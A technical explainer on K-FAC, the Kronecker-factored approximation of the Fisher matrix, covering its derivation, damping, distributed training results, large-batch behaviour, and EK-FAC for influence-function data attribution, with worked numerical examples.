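# K-FAC: Kronecker-factored curvature for neural network training and data attribution

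## How K-FAC approximates the natural gradient

K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) estimates how a neural network's loss curves around its current weights, in a form that takes little computation to invert. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced it as a way to train networks in fewer steps. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, list later uses, including Bayesian deep learning, tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and pruning and merging models. In each case the obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix, which has as many rows and columns as the network has weights. K-FAC replaces this matrix with two small matrices per layer.

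### Gradients, curvature and the Fisher

Training lowers a loss, which measures how badly the network's predictions fit the training data. Gradient descent computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The slope alone does not determine how large a step is safe. For example, if the loss is ½(100x² + y²) for two weights x and y, any step size above 0.02 makes x overshoot zero by more each time. At 0.02, y shrinks by only 2% per step, so the steep direction limits progress along the shallow one.

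Second derivatives supply the missing information. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives, and Newton's method multiplies the gradient by its inverse, which reaches the minimum in one step in this example. Any matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step is called a preconditioner. The Hessian of a neural network often has negative eigenvalues, and a Newton step can increase the loss along those directions, so the Gauss-Newton matrix usually replaces it. The chain rule splits the Hessian into a term for the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and a term for the curvature of the network, weighted by the errors in the outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first term. It has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, and *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner,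 Balles and Hennig, 2019) proves that it approaches the Hessian as the errors shrink.

The natural gradient comes from a different question, namely how to measure the size of a step. The ordinary gradient is the steepest direction if size means distance moved by the weights. Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, pointed out that this is the wrong notion of steepness when the parameter space has a structure of its own. For a network that outputs probabilities, the natural gradient is the direction that changes the loss most per unit of change in the predictions, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its formula is F⁻¹∇h, where ∇h is the ordinary gradient and F is the Fisher information matrix:

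F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

Here E is the average over inputs x from the training data and labels y drawn from the model's own predictions p(y|x). For example, suppose a model has one weight θ and predicts "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, the Fisher is 0.25. At θ = 5, the model already predicts "yes" with probability 99.3%, so a small change in θ alters the prediction much less than at θ = 0, and the Fisher is about 0.0066. The natural gradient therefore multiplies the slope by 4 at θ = 0 and by about 150 at θ = 5.

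For the common losses, squared error and cross-entropy, the Fisher equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. The natural gradient is therefore also an approximate Newton step, so methods from classical optimization apply to it.

The Fisher matrix is usually too large to store or invert. A network with n weights has a Fisher with n² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of n³ operations. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Fisher has 10¹² entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each. One alternative is to keep only the diagonal, which gives per-weight scaling like Adam's but ignores every interaction between weights. Hessian-free optimization, which Martens proposed in 2010, avoids forming the matrix by solving for the step iteratively. This can take hundreds of matrix-vector products, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient.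 It also has to estimate the curvature from one batch of data at a time.

### Two small matrices for one layer

Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W to give s = Wa. (Martens and Grosse append a constant 1 to a, so that W includes the biases.) For one training example, backpropagation computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to s. The gradient with respect to W is the outer product gaᵀ, so the weight from input j to output i has gradient gᵢaⱼ.

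K-FAC exploits this product form. The Fisher treats the weights as one long vector, and stacking the columns of gaᵀ gives a ⊗ g. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the matrix on its left by that entry times the whole matrix on its right. Multiplying a ⊗ g by its own transpose gives aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ, so the exact Fisher block for the layer is

E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ].

K-FAC replaces the average of the product by the product of the averages:

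E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ G.

The activation factor, A, measures how the layer's inputs vary together, and the gradient factor, G, does the same for the gradients at its outputs. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each factor has a million entries, so the two together have 2 million, compared with 10¹² in the exact block. Both factors are averages, so an optimizer can keep updating them over many batches without using more memory.

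The inverse is just as compact, because (A ⊗ G)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹. Two inversions of 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, around 2 × 10⁹ operations, take the place of one that would need around 10¹⁸. Nobody has to write out the Kronecker product either. If V is the layer's gradient in matrix form, averaged over the batch, the preconditioned gradient is

G⁻¹VA⁻¹.

Dangel and colleagues note that the order of the factors reverses to G ⊗ A in code, because implementations flatten a weight matrix by laying its rows end to end, whereas the convention in the literature is to stack its columns.

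A layer with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to work by hand. Let A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], written row by row, so that the inputs tend to be active together. Let G = diag(1, 0.5) and V = [[3, 0], [0, 3]]. Then A⁻¹ = ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]], and VA⁻¹ = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. Multiplying by G⁻¹ = diag(1, 2) doubles the second row:

G⁻¹VA⁻¹ = [[2, −1], [−2, 4]]

The off-diagonal weights change even though their gradient was zero. Because the inputs overlap, changing the weight on one input also disturbs the output on examples where the other is active, and the off-diagonal entries compensate for that. A diagonal rescaling of V can't do this because it multiplies each entry by its own number, which leaves the zero entries at zero.

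### The blocks between layers

The Fisher of the whole network is a grid of such blocks, and the off-diagonal blocks describe how the gradients of different layers vary together. The same factoring works for these blocks, but Martens and Grosse knew of no efficient general way to invert the resulting matrix. The basic version of K-FAC therefore sets the off-diagonal blocks to zero and inverts each layer's block separately.

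Martens and Grosse base their justification on the inverse of the Fisher rather than the Fisher itself. An entry in the inverse of a covariance matrix is large only if one variable helps to predict another when all the others are also known. The best predictors of a weight's gradient should be the gradients in the same layer, followed by those in adjacent layers, because backpropagation passes information only between adjacent layers. In a small digit classifier, they found that the large entries in the inverse of their factored matrix were in the blocks for the same layer or for adjacent layers, while the matrix itself had no such pattern.

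Their block-tridiagonal version uses this. It keeps the factored blocks for each layer and for each pair of adjacent layers, then fills in the others so that the *inverse* is zero outside those positions. Setting the distant blocks of the Fisher itself to zero would give a different matrix. On three autoencoder problems, in which a network learns to reconstruct its input, this version typically made 25% to 40% more progress per step than the block-diagonal one. But each step takes more computation, and Martens and Grosse concluded that the block-diagonal version was probably better overall.

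*On "Natural" Learning and Pruning in Multilayered Perceptrons* (Heskes, 2000) is the closest forerunner. It derived a similar layer-by-layer approximation and used the same identity to invert it. Heskes also interpreted the block-diagonal matrix as the curvature of a simple measure of change, which takes the change in each layer's outputs s, squares it with G as the weighting, and averages over the data. G converts a change in s into an approximate change in the predictions, using the same average conversion for all examples. Martens and Grosse mostly added features that made the method practical on larger networks. They estimated G by sampling, where Heskes computed it exactly, added momentum, and replaced a hand-set damping constant with damping that adapts during training.

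### When the average of a product is not the product of averages

Replacing E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] by A ⊗ G is exact if the products of inputs are statistically independent of the products of output gradients. Real networks violate this condition, and an example with a single weight shows how large the error can be. If (a, g) is (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal chance, the exact value E[a²g²] is 0, but E[a²] and E[g²] are both 2, so K-FAC gives 4. Something like this happens when a unit is active only on examples that the network already predicts with near certainty. K-FAC then assigns curvature to a weight that has none, and its step is too short. Underestimating curvature is more dangerous because it makes the step too long. If (a, g) is (2, 2) or (0, 0) with equal chance, the exact value is 8, but K-FAC again gives 4, which doubles the step length. Damping guards against such long steps by adding a multiple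 of the identity before the inversion.

Martens and Grosse derived a formula for the error in terms of cumulants, which extend the mean and the covariance to larger groups of variables. A third- or fourth-order cumulant measures interaction among three or four variables that their pairwise relations do not account for. For a pair of weights, the error is the fourth-order cumulant of the two inputs and two gradients, plus two third-order cumulants, each multiplied by the mean of an input. These cumulants are all zero when the variables are jointly Gaussian, so K-FAC's factoring is exact in that case. The formula requires gradients with mean zero, so to apply it to the example above, let g be +2 or −2 with equal probability whenever a is 0. The exact value is still 0 and K-FAC's value is still 4. The fourth-order cumulant is zero and each third-order term contributes −2, which together give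 the difference of −4.

A network's activity need not be close to Gaussian, and Martens and Grosse offered no argument that it should be. They checked one case, a tanh network with four hidden layers of 20 units, partly trained on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. Summed over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers, the error was 2894.4. The formula's upper bound, which adds up the sizes of the cumulant terms so that none cancel, was 4134.6. This supports the formula's explanation of where the error comes from. It is weaker evidence that the error is small, since neither figure is relative to the size of the Fisher. Martens and Grosse relied on side-by-side images of the Fisher and its approximation to show that.

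A more recent measurement compares the factoring with K-FAC's other shortcuts. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, trained tanh networks on 1,617 small images of digits and computed the exact Hessian. They then applied the approximations one at a time, checking at each stage how well the approximate inverse undid the Hessian. They split the Kronecker step into two parts. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ G can point in the wrong directions, and its eigenvalues, which are products of one eigenvalue of A and one of G, can misstate the curvature along those directions. For a network of depth 8 and width 16, the shares of the total error were:

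| Approximation | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix for the Hessian | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| No blocks between layers | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| Kronecker eigenvectors | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% |
| Kronecker eigenvalues | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% |

Factoring within layers accounts for 85% to 92% of the error here. Dropping the blocks between layers accounts for much less, though its share was about 20% in the wider, shallower networks that Hong and colleagues also tested. The EK-FAC variant can correct the eigenvalue part of the error by measuring the curvature along each eigenvector directly. Hong and colleagues tested only small fully connected networks, so it is unknown whether these proportions hold for transformers.

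### Sampled labels and training labels

The labels in the Fisher come from the model's predictions, not from the training set. In practice, K-FAC samples one label per example from the predicted distribution, then runs an extra backward pass with these labels as targets to compute the vectors g used in G. The gradient V still comes from the real labels, and A does not depend on labels. Martens and Grosse found a single extra pass sufficient. Sampling the labels also shortens the error formula. In general, the average of a product of four variables expands into 15 terms, but with sampled labels 10 of them are zero, because g then averages zero and is uncorrelated with anything from the forward pass. Two of the remaining five terms add up to K-FAC's approximation, and the other three are the error.

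Building G from the gradients already computed in training avoids the extra pass, but the result approximates the empirical Fisher, which uses the training labels in place of sampled ones. Despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sample estimate of the Fisher, and a model with one weight shows the problem. Suppose the model predicts θ for a target y, with error r = θ − y and loss ½r². The gradient is r and the Fisher is 1, so a natural gradient step has length |r| and lands on the target. The empirical Fisher is r², so using it gives a step of length 1/|r|, which moves θ by only 0.1 when the error is 10 and by 10 when the error is 0.1.

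Kunstner and colleagues showed that the problem is general. As a model comes to fit every training example, the empirical Fisher shrinks to zero, while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian. They also compared the two as preconditioners on small linear problems. On the Boston housing data, steps from the empirical Fisher could point almost opposite to the natural gradient. On a breast cancer classification task, the steps had the right direction but the wrong length, and on another task, a1a, the empirical Fisher worked fine. Martens had raised similar objections in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014).

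The standard defence of the empirical Fisher is that it converges to the Fisher once the model fits the data well. Kunstner and colleagues reply that this requires a model that can represent the true distribution of labels, and enough data relative to the model's capacity. They add that large networks instead fit their training sets almost perfectly, which drives the individual gradients towards zero. They do not deny that methods based on the empirical Fisher often work, but suggest that this may be because the matrix measures noise in the gradient, and taking shorter steps in noisy directions helps for reasons unrelated to curvature.

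*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (Che, 2026) bounds the difference between the gradient factor G computed from observed labels and G computed from sampled labels. The paper's optimizer uses the observed training labels. For softmax cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the two versions of G differ at the network's output by at most three times the distance between the true label distribution and the model's. For a hidden layer, the bound also includes the squared norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that links that layer to the output. The bound covers only G, not the Kronecker error.

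Observed and sampled labels can give similar values of G but very different steps, because K-FAC uses the inverse of G. Suppose there are two classes and the label is never in doubt. When the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the average squared gradient at that output is 0.01 with observed labels and 0.09 with sampled ones. At a probability of 0.99, the values are 0.0001 and 0.0099. The difference has shrunk from 0.08 to 0.0098, as the bound implies, but the ratio has grown from 9 to 99, and without damping the ratio determines how much the step lengths differ. Che gives the same warning about models that nearly fit their data. Sampled labels remain the safer choice, though they require one more backward pass.

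### Invariance to linear changes

Following the exact natural gradient in very small steps moves the predictions along the same path however the model is parameterized. K-FAC keeps part of this property, since linear changes to a layer's inputs and outputs do not alter the effect of its steps on the predictions. Suppose one input is in centimetres instead of metres. The input becomes 100 times larger, so its weight and every update to that weight should become 100 times smaller. Gradient descent makes the update 100 times larger, because the gradient for that weight grows by a factor of 100. In K-FAC, the entry of A for that input also grows, by a factor of 10,000, so the update shrinks by a factor of 100, as required.

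When any invertible matrix Ω is applied to the inputs, the gradient V becomes VΩᵀ and A becomes ΩAΩᵀ. The update then becomes G⁻¹VA⁻¹Ω⁻¹, which is the old update expressed in the new weights. Martens and Grosse prove this result for both versions of K-FAC and for changes to both the inputs and outputs of each layer, including shifts of the activations. K-FAC therefore takes the same path with logistic units as with tanh units, given equivalent starting weights, because each function is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. They also show that a block-diagonal K-FAC step equals a plain gradient step in a transformed network whose activations and gradients have zero mean, unit variance and no correlations within a layer.

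The proofs assume negligible damping, no momentum, and a learning rate that does not depend on the parameterization. The first assumption fails in practice. Damping adds a multiple of the identity to A and G, and the identity does not change with the units of the inputs, so a damped K-FAC step is only approximately invariant.

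## Training a network with K-FAC, on one machine and on many

An optimizer has to turn the preconditioned gradient G⁻¹VA⁻¹ into a change in the weights. The curvature estimated from A and G is partly wrong, and a quadratic model of the loss is accurate only near the current weights. Much of the K-FAC algorithm therefore deals with how far to move.

### One training step

In the 2015 version by Martens and Grosse, a step runs as follows:

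1. Run a batch forward through the network, then run the backward pass with the training labels. This gives the gradient V for each layer.
2. For one eighth of the batch, sample labels from the model's predictions and run a second backward pass. This gives the vectors g that go into G.
3. Update running averages of A and G. The new average is ε times the old one plus 1 − ε times the estimate from this batch, with ε = min(1 − 1/k, 0.95) at step k.
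4. Every 20 steps, and at each of the first three, add damping to A and G and invert them. At other steps, reuse the old inverses.
5. Compute a proposal Δ = −G⁻¹VA⁻¹ for each layer.
6. Choose a step size α and a momentum coefficient μ, and change the weights by δ = αΔ + μδ₀, where δ₀ is the previous change.

With ε at 0.95, an old batch's weight in the averages halves about every 14 steps, so the factors keep up with the network as it changes.

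The last step uses a quadratic model of the loss:

M(δ) = h + ∇hᵀδ + ½δᵀ(F + λI)δ

Here h is the current loss, F is the exact Fisher and λ is the damping strength. (Weight decay adds a constant to λ.) The algorithm never forms F. It needs only a few numbers such as ΔᵀFΔ, which it computes from a quarter of the batch. Minimizing M over α and μ then means solving two linear equations. Without momentum, the solution is

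α = −∇hᵀΔ / (ΔᵀFΔ + λ‖Δ‖²).

Multiplying the proposal Δ by α corrects its length. Suppose a single weight has an exact curvature of 8, K-FAC estimates it as 4, and the gradient is 8. The proposal is −2, twice as long as it should be. With λ = 0, the formula gives α = 16/32 = 0.5, which reduces the step to the correct value of −1. In a larger network, α scales every component of Δ equally, so the direction of Δ can still be wrong.

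### Damping

The usual form of damping adds λI to each block of the Fisher. But A ⊗ G + λI is a sum of two Kronecker products, so inverting A and G separately no longer inverts the block. Martens and Grosse damp the factors instead:

(A + π√λ I) ⊗ (G + (1/π)√λ I)

Multiplying this out gives A ⊗ G + λI plus two unwanted terms, π√λ I ⊗ G and (1/π)√λ A ⊗ I. The number π balances these terms, and its square is the average eigenvalue of A divided by the average eigenvalue of G. For example, if these averages are 100 and 0.01 and λ = 0.01, then π = 100. The formula then adds 10 to the diagonal of A and 0.001 to the diagonal of G, which is 10% of the average eigenvalue in each case. With π = 1, it would add 0.1 to both, which is negligible for A but ten times the average eigenvalue of G. Martens and Grosse found that factored damping often worked better than adding λI exactly, for reasons they called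 "somewhat mysterious".

If damping is too weak, steps fail to lower the loss. On a partly trained autoencoder, Martens and Grosse found that the raw proposal Δ gave no improvement unless the damping was very strong, but rescaling it by α made much weaker damping usable. If damping is too strong, curvature has little effect on the step. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1. Without damping, K-FAC multiplies the gradient in the flat direction by 100 times as much as in the steep one. With λ = 1,000, the ratio is only 1.1, so the step is little more than a short gradient descent step.

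Every five steps, the algorithm adjusts λ using the ratio of the actual change in the loss to the change that M predicted. If the ratio is above 3/4, it treats M as reliable and multiplies λ by 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If the ratio is below 1/4, it divides λ by the same factor. Martens and Grosse started from λ = 150 and warned that a poor starting value or rate of change could slow training considerably.

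They also gave the factors their own damping strength, γ, in place of √λ, because this damping must also compensate for the Kronecker approximation. Every 20 steps, the algorithm tries the current γ, a value about 40% smaller and one about 67% larger, and keeps whichever gives the lowest M.

Some later versions of K-FAC drop most of these mechanisms. In *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, Grosse and Martens (2016) found that the adapted step size, momentum and damping stayed nearly constant on image classifiers. Fixed values performed about as well, so Grosse and Martens reported results for a simpler method with a tuned learning rate, momentum of 0.9 and γ = 0.001.

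### What a step costs

For a network with ℓ layers of d units and a batch of m examples, Martens and Grosse estimate the cost of an SGD step as (2C₁ + C₂)ℓd²m. C₁ is a constant for a forward or backward pass, and C₂ is one for forming the weight gradients. Block-diagonal K-FAC with the settings above costs

(3.425C₁ + 1.25C₂)ℓd²m + 0.055C₃ℓd³ + 1.1C₅ℓd² min(d, m).

If C₁ and C₂ are equal, the first term is about 1.6 times the computation SGD needs. Using the whole batch in steps 2 and 6 would raise this to about 3.5 times. But Martens and Grosse had to go back to the whole batch in step 6 when they used smaller batches and when a network without weight decay overfit heavily.

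The second term is for inverting the factors and the third for multiplying the gradient by the inverses. The figure of 1.6 includes neither. Inversion is several times slower than matrix multiplication and hard to parallelize on a GPU, so it can take up most of the computing time if done at every step. Refreshing the inverses every 20 steps only modestly reduced the quality of the updates. The gradient still has to be multiplied by the inverses at every step, but this takes less computation when the batch is smaller than the layer. The gradient is then a product of two thin matrices, and K-FAC can multiply each of them by an inverse before combining them. Standard weight decay rules out this shortcut because it adds a full matrix to the gradient.

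### The 2015 experiments

Martens and Grosse tested K-FAC on three deep autoencoders, trained on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), curves (CURVES) and faces (FACES). The baseline was SGD with Nesterov momentum, which earlier researchers had tuned for these problems. K-FAC made orders of magnitude more progress per step and was much faster in wall-clock time on a single GPU. The block-tridiagonal version of K-FAC made more progress per step than the block-diagonal version, but its advantage in wall-clock time was only moderate, partly because it needs singular value decompositions instead of plain inverses.

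Without momentum, K-FAC was not significantly faster than the baseline. Martens and Grosse explain that choosing α and μ with the exact Fisher lets successive steps correct for errors in the approximate Fisher.

The step counts are not directly comparable because K-FAC's batch grew from 1,000 examples to the entire training set by step 500, while SGD kept a fixed batch of 250 or 500, chosen to give the fastest progress per second. The timings are fairer, since each method used a batch schedule that suited it, but they cover only training error. Martens and Grosse did not compare K-FAC with diagonal methods such as Adam because, in their experience, those methods did worse than the baseline on such problems.

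### Convolutions and transformers

The derivation of A and G assumes that a layer uses its weights once per example. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so the gradient of a filter weight is a sum over positions. Its square then contains a product for every pair of positions. Grosse and Martens simplify this with three assumptions:

- The layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs.
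- The statistics for two positions depend only on the offset between them.
- Gradients at different positions are uncorrelated.

K-FAC then computes A from the image patches that the filter covers, summing their outer products over positions and averaging over examples. G is the average outer product of the output gradients over positions and examples. In the second convolution layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, the exact block would have 60.5 billion entries, while the two factors are 1,201 × 1,201 and 128 × 128.

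Grosse and Martens checked the third assumption on two trained networks and found only weak correlations between positions. They traced this to max-pooling, which passes a gradient only to the largest value in each neighbourhood. When they replaced it with average pooling, the correlations became much stronger, so the approximation may be worse for networks with little max-pooling.

On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the method reached 19% test error in 3 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for tuned SGD. With batches of 4,096, it reached 10% training error in 300 updates, while SGD needed 6,000. Adam and two other diagonal methods did not beat SGD with momentum.

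Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also share weights, since each weight matrix multiplies the vector for every token. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen et al., 2023) describes two ways to form the factors. K-FAC-expand treats each token as a separate example. K-FAC-reduce first averages the inputs over the tokens in a sequence and sums the output gradients over the same tokens. This leaves one pair of vectors per sequence and takes less computation.

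Whether expand or reduce is more accurate depends on the loss. Suppose one weight multiplies the inputs of two tokens, 1 and −1, and each token has its own label. If the output gradients are independent with mean zero and mean square 1, the exact curvature is 2. Expand gives this value, but reduce gives 0 because the inputs average to zero. Suppose instead that both inputs are 1 and the loss depends only on the sum of the outputs. The two gradients are then equal, and if their mean square is still 1, the exact curvature is 4. Reduce gives 4 and expand gives 2. Predicting every next token resembles the first case, and classifying an image from pooled patches resembles the second.

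Eschenhagen and colleagues prove that each variant is exact in its own setting for deep linear networks. The two variants performed similarly in training a vision transformer and a graph neural network. Both reached the target in 50% to 75% of the steps that a first-order reference run took, with a similar saving in time. The experiments did not include a language model, so they do not establish how K-FAC performs in language-model pretraining.

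### Dividing the work among machines

In ordinary distributed training, each GPU holds a copy of the network, processes its share of the batch and exchanges gradients with the others. With K-FAC, the GPUs also have to form the factors, invert them and share the results.

Ba, Grosse and Martens (2017), in *Distributed Second-Order Optimization Using Kronecker-Factored Approximations*, ran this work in parallel with training. Most GPUs computed gradients, one computed the statistics for A and G from separate batches, and CPUs inverted the factors while training continued with older inverses. A step took 5% to 10% longer than an SGD step with the same batch size. On ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.3 million labelled images, K-FAC trained the GoogLeNet classifier 3.5 times as fast as SGD with standard batch normalization, a technique that rescales each unit's inputs within a batch. It was 1.5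 to 2 times as fast as SGD with an improved form of batch normalization.

AlexNet was a harder test because one of its layers has 9,216 inputs, which makes the factor A too large to invert often. Ba and colleagues split A into a Kronecker product of two smaller factors, one for image positions and one for channels. K-FAC was 1.5 times as fast as the improved baseline, even with inverses that were several hundred steps old.

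These experiments simulated a cluster on one server with eight GPUs and measured optimization speed rather than the best attainable accuracy. Osawa, Tsuji and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Distributed Second-Order Optimization Using Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, objected that the SGD baseline for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, reached only about 70% accuracy, and they set out to reach 75%.

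In Osawa and colleagues' system, every GPU computes the factors A and G for all layers from its own images. The GPUs then sum these factors and divide the layers among themselves. Each GPU inverts the factors for its layers, preconditions those layers' gradients and sends the results to the other GPUs. Osawa and colleagues used the empirical Fisher, so they needed no extra backward pass. The factors changed quickly for about 500 steps and then settled, so the refresh interval could grow to 20 steps.

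On 1,024 GPUs with a batch of 32,768, the system trained ResNet-50 to 74.9% accuracy in 10 minutes and 1,760 steps. This was competitive, but Osawa and colleagues list faster SGD runs. One reached 76.3% in 2.2 minutes on 1,024 of Google's TPU chips, and another reached 75.3% in 2.0 minutes on 3,456 GPUs of the same model as theirs. They report no time for their best-known result, 75% accuracy in 978 steps with a batch of 131,072.

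In *Convolutional Neural Network Training with Distributed K-FAC*, Pauloski, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared K-FAC with SGD on the same machines. They assigned individual factors to GPUs instead of whole layers, so A and G for one layer could go to different GPUs. Each GPU computed the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of its factors and sent them to all the others. Every GPU could then precondition the gradients locally, and steps without a refresh needed no more communication than SGD.

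K-FAC's training time and accuracy depended on how often it refreshed its eigendecompositions, one round of which took about 1.5 seconds for ResNet-50 on 64 GPUs. On the same GPUs, SGD reached 76.2% accuracy in 178 minutes. K-FAC matched that accuracy in 152 minutes when it refreshed every 100 steps, and reached 76.1% in 128 minutes when it refreshed every 500. Refreshing every 1,000 steps saved only 4 more minutes and lowered accuracy to 75.5%, below the 75.9% that the MLPerf benchmark requires.

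K-FAC trained ResNet-50 in 18% to 25% less time than SGD on 16 to 256 GPUs. The advantage shrank for larger networks, and on ResNet-152 with 256 GPUs K-FAC was 11% slower. Pauloski and colleagues give two reasons. Every GPU forms factors for every layer, so adding GPUs does not shorten that work. The factors also differ greatly in size, so GPUs handling small factors sit idle while others finish. The timings assume 55 epochs (passes through the training data) for K-FAC and the usual 90 for SGD, so an SGD schedule tuned for fewer epochs might reduce K-FAC's advantage.

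Pauloski and colleagues also found that eigendecompositions gave better accuracy than explicit inverses, 92.9% against 91.7% on CIFAR-10 with a batch of 1,024. But the two versions also differ in their damping. The eigendecomposition version adds γ to each product of eigenvalues, while the inverse version adds γ to A and G separately, without π or the square root. For γ = 0.001, the damped curvature is at least 0.001 with eigendecompositions but can be as low as 0.000001 with inverses. This weaker damping could explain some of the difference in accuracy.

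### Large batches

Distributing K-FAC helps most if a larger batch greatly reduces the number of steps. Early experiments suggested that it could. In the MNIST autoencoder experiment, K-FAC's progress per step grew more than proportionally with batch size, while SGD gained much less. Ba and colleagues saw nearly proportional gains on GoogLeNet up to a batch of 2,048.

*Inefficiency of K-FAC for Large Batch Size Training* (Ma, Montague and colleagues, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion. They used K-FAC and SGD to train small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and AlexNet on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with batches from 128 to 16,384. They tried 64 combinations of settings for each method and batch size, and allowed more epochs for larger batches. Both methods showed diminishing returns almost from the smallest batch, and in every case K-FAC fell further short than SGD of gains proportional to batch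 size. K-FAC was also no more accurate than SGD. They counted only training steps, so including the time K-FAC spends inverting matrices would make it look worse.

The results of Osawa and colleagues on ImageNet show where the returns diminish on a larger problem:

| Batch size | Epochs | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 35 | 10,948 | 75.1% |
| 8,192 | 35 | 5,434 | 75.2% |
| 16,384 | 35 | 2,737 | 75.2% |
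| 32,768 | 45 | 1,760 | 75.3% |
| 65,536 | 60 | 1,173 | 75.0% |
| 131,072 | 100 | 978 | 75.0% |

Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps up to a batch size of 16,384. The last doubling saves only 17% of the steps and requires 67% more passes through the data. K-FAC therefore has a critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few steps, but on ImageNet it is far above the range where Ma and colleagues saw diminishing returns.

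Dataset size may account for part of this difference. A batch of 16,384 is a third of CIFAR-10's training set but little more than 1% of ImageNet's. The baselines also differ. Only Ma and colleagues tuned SGD as thoroughly as K-FAC at every batch size. They also used batch normalization, which does some of the same rescaling as K-FAC and was absent from the 2015 autoencoders. Osawa and colleagues ran no SGD baseline. The closest match in their list is an SGD run with a batch of 65,536 that took 1,800 steps to reach 75.8%, whereas K-FAC took 1,173 to reach 75.0%. This suggests that K-FAC needs fewer steps on ImageNet, though the accuracies and training recipes differ. Ma and colleagues found no such advantage on small datasets.

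In their tuning runs, the range of K-FAC settings that gave high accuracy in a fixed number of epochs shrank as the batch size grew. The best learning rate rose with the damping, so a search that varies only one of the two can miss good combinations.

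## Measuring the influence of training data with EK-FAC

K-FAC's curvature estimate is also useful after training, for tracing a model's output to the training examples that contributed to it. Because the weights no longer change, the factors need to be inverted only once, and every later calculation can reuse the result. This largely avoids the repeated inversion that limits K-FAC as an optimizer.

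### The influence score

An influence function estimates how a chosen output would change if one training example had slightly more weight in the loss. Retraining with the new weighting would measure this change directly, but doing so for every example would take far too much compute. The influence function instead takes one approximate Newton step from the trained weights.

Let r be the gradient of the loss on the training example. An extra weight of ε on that example moves the minimum of the loss by about −ε(F + λI)⁻¹r, where F is the Fisher information matrix, standing in for the Hessian, and λ is the damping. Let q be the gradient of the loss on the query, meaning the output to explain. The query's loss then changes by −ε times the influence score:

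qᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹r

A positive score means that giving the example more weight makes the output more likely. For a training set of N examples, adding a second copy of an example means setting ε = 1/N, and removing it means setting ε = −1/N.

The two gradients take little compute, but F is far too large to invert. The standard solution was LiSSA, which, like Hessian-free optimization, approximates (F + λI)⁻¹q through repeated matrix-vector products. It often needs thousands of these products and has to start again for every query. Ignoring curvature and using the plain dot product qᵀr takes much less compute.

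An influence score can differ a lot from the dot product of the two gradients. Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures of 4 and 0.25, the query gradient is (2, 1) and the training gradient is (1, 4). The dot product is 2 + 4 = 6. Without damping, the influence score is 2/4 + 4/0.25 = 16.5. Nearly all of it comes from the second weight, where the loss is flat and a small push moves the minimum a long way. Adding damping of 0.75 raises the curvatures to 4.75 and 1 and lowers the score to about 4.4.

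Damping can also change which example ranks first. A second training example, with gradient (12, 0), scores 6 without damping, well below the first example's 16.5. With damping of 0.75, it scores 5.1 and ranks ahead of the first.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) introduced EK-FAC as an improved optimizer. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of K-FAC's matrix A ⊗ G, each of which combines an eigenvector of A with one of G. It replaces their eigenvalues, which can be inaccurate estimates of the curvature, with the measured mean squared gradient along each eigenvector.

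Let the columns of U be the eigenvectors of A, and those of P the eigenvectors of G. For each example, EK-FAC rotates the layer's gradient matrix D into PᵀDU and squares every entry. Averaging these squares over the data gives a matrix Λ of the same shape as the layer's weights, with one curvature per eigenvector. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient V, EK-FAC rotates V in the same way, divides each entry by the matching entry of Λ plus λ, and rotates the result back:

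P[(PᵀVU) ⊘ (Λ + λ)]Uᵀ

The symbol ⊘ means entry-by-entry division. Adding λ to each curvature is the same as adding λI to the whole block, so EK-FAC doesn't need the factored damping that K-FAC uses in training. In the one-weight example where the true curvature is 0 but K-FAC gives 4, EK-FAC gives 0.

George and colleagues prove that EK-FAC's matrix is at least as close to the true one as K-FAC's, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. They add that this does not guarantee a better preconditioned gradient. An inverse is most sensitive to small curvatures, which contribute little to that sum. For example, estimating a curvature of 0.001 as 0.01 barely changes the matrix but makes the corresponding part of an undamped score ten times too small.

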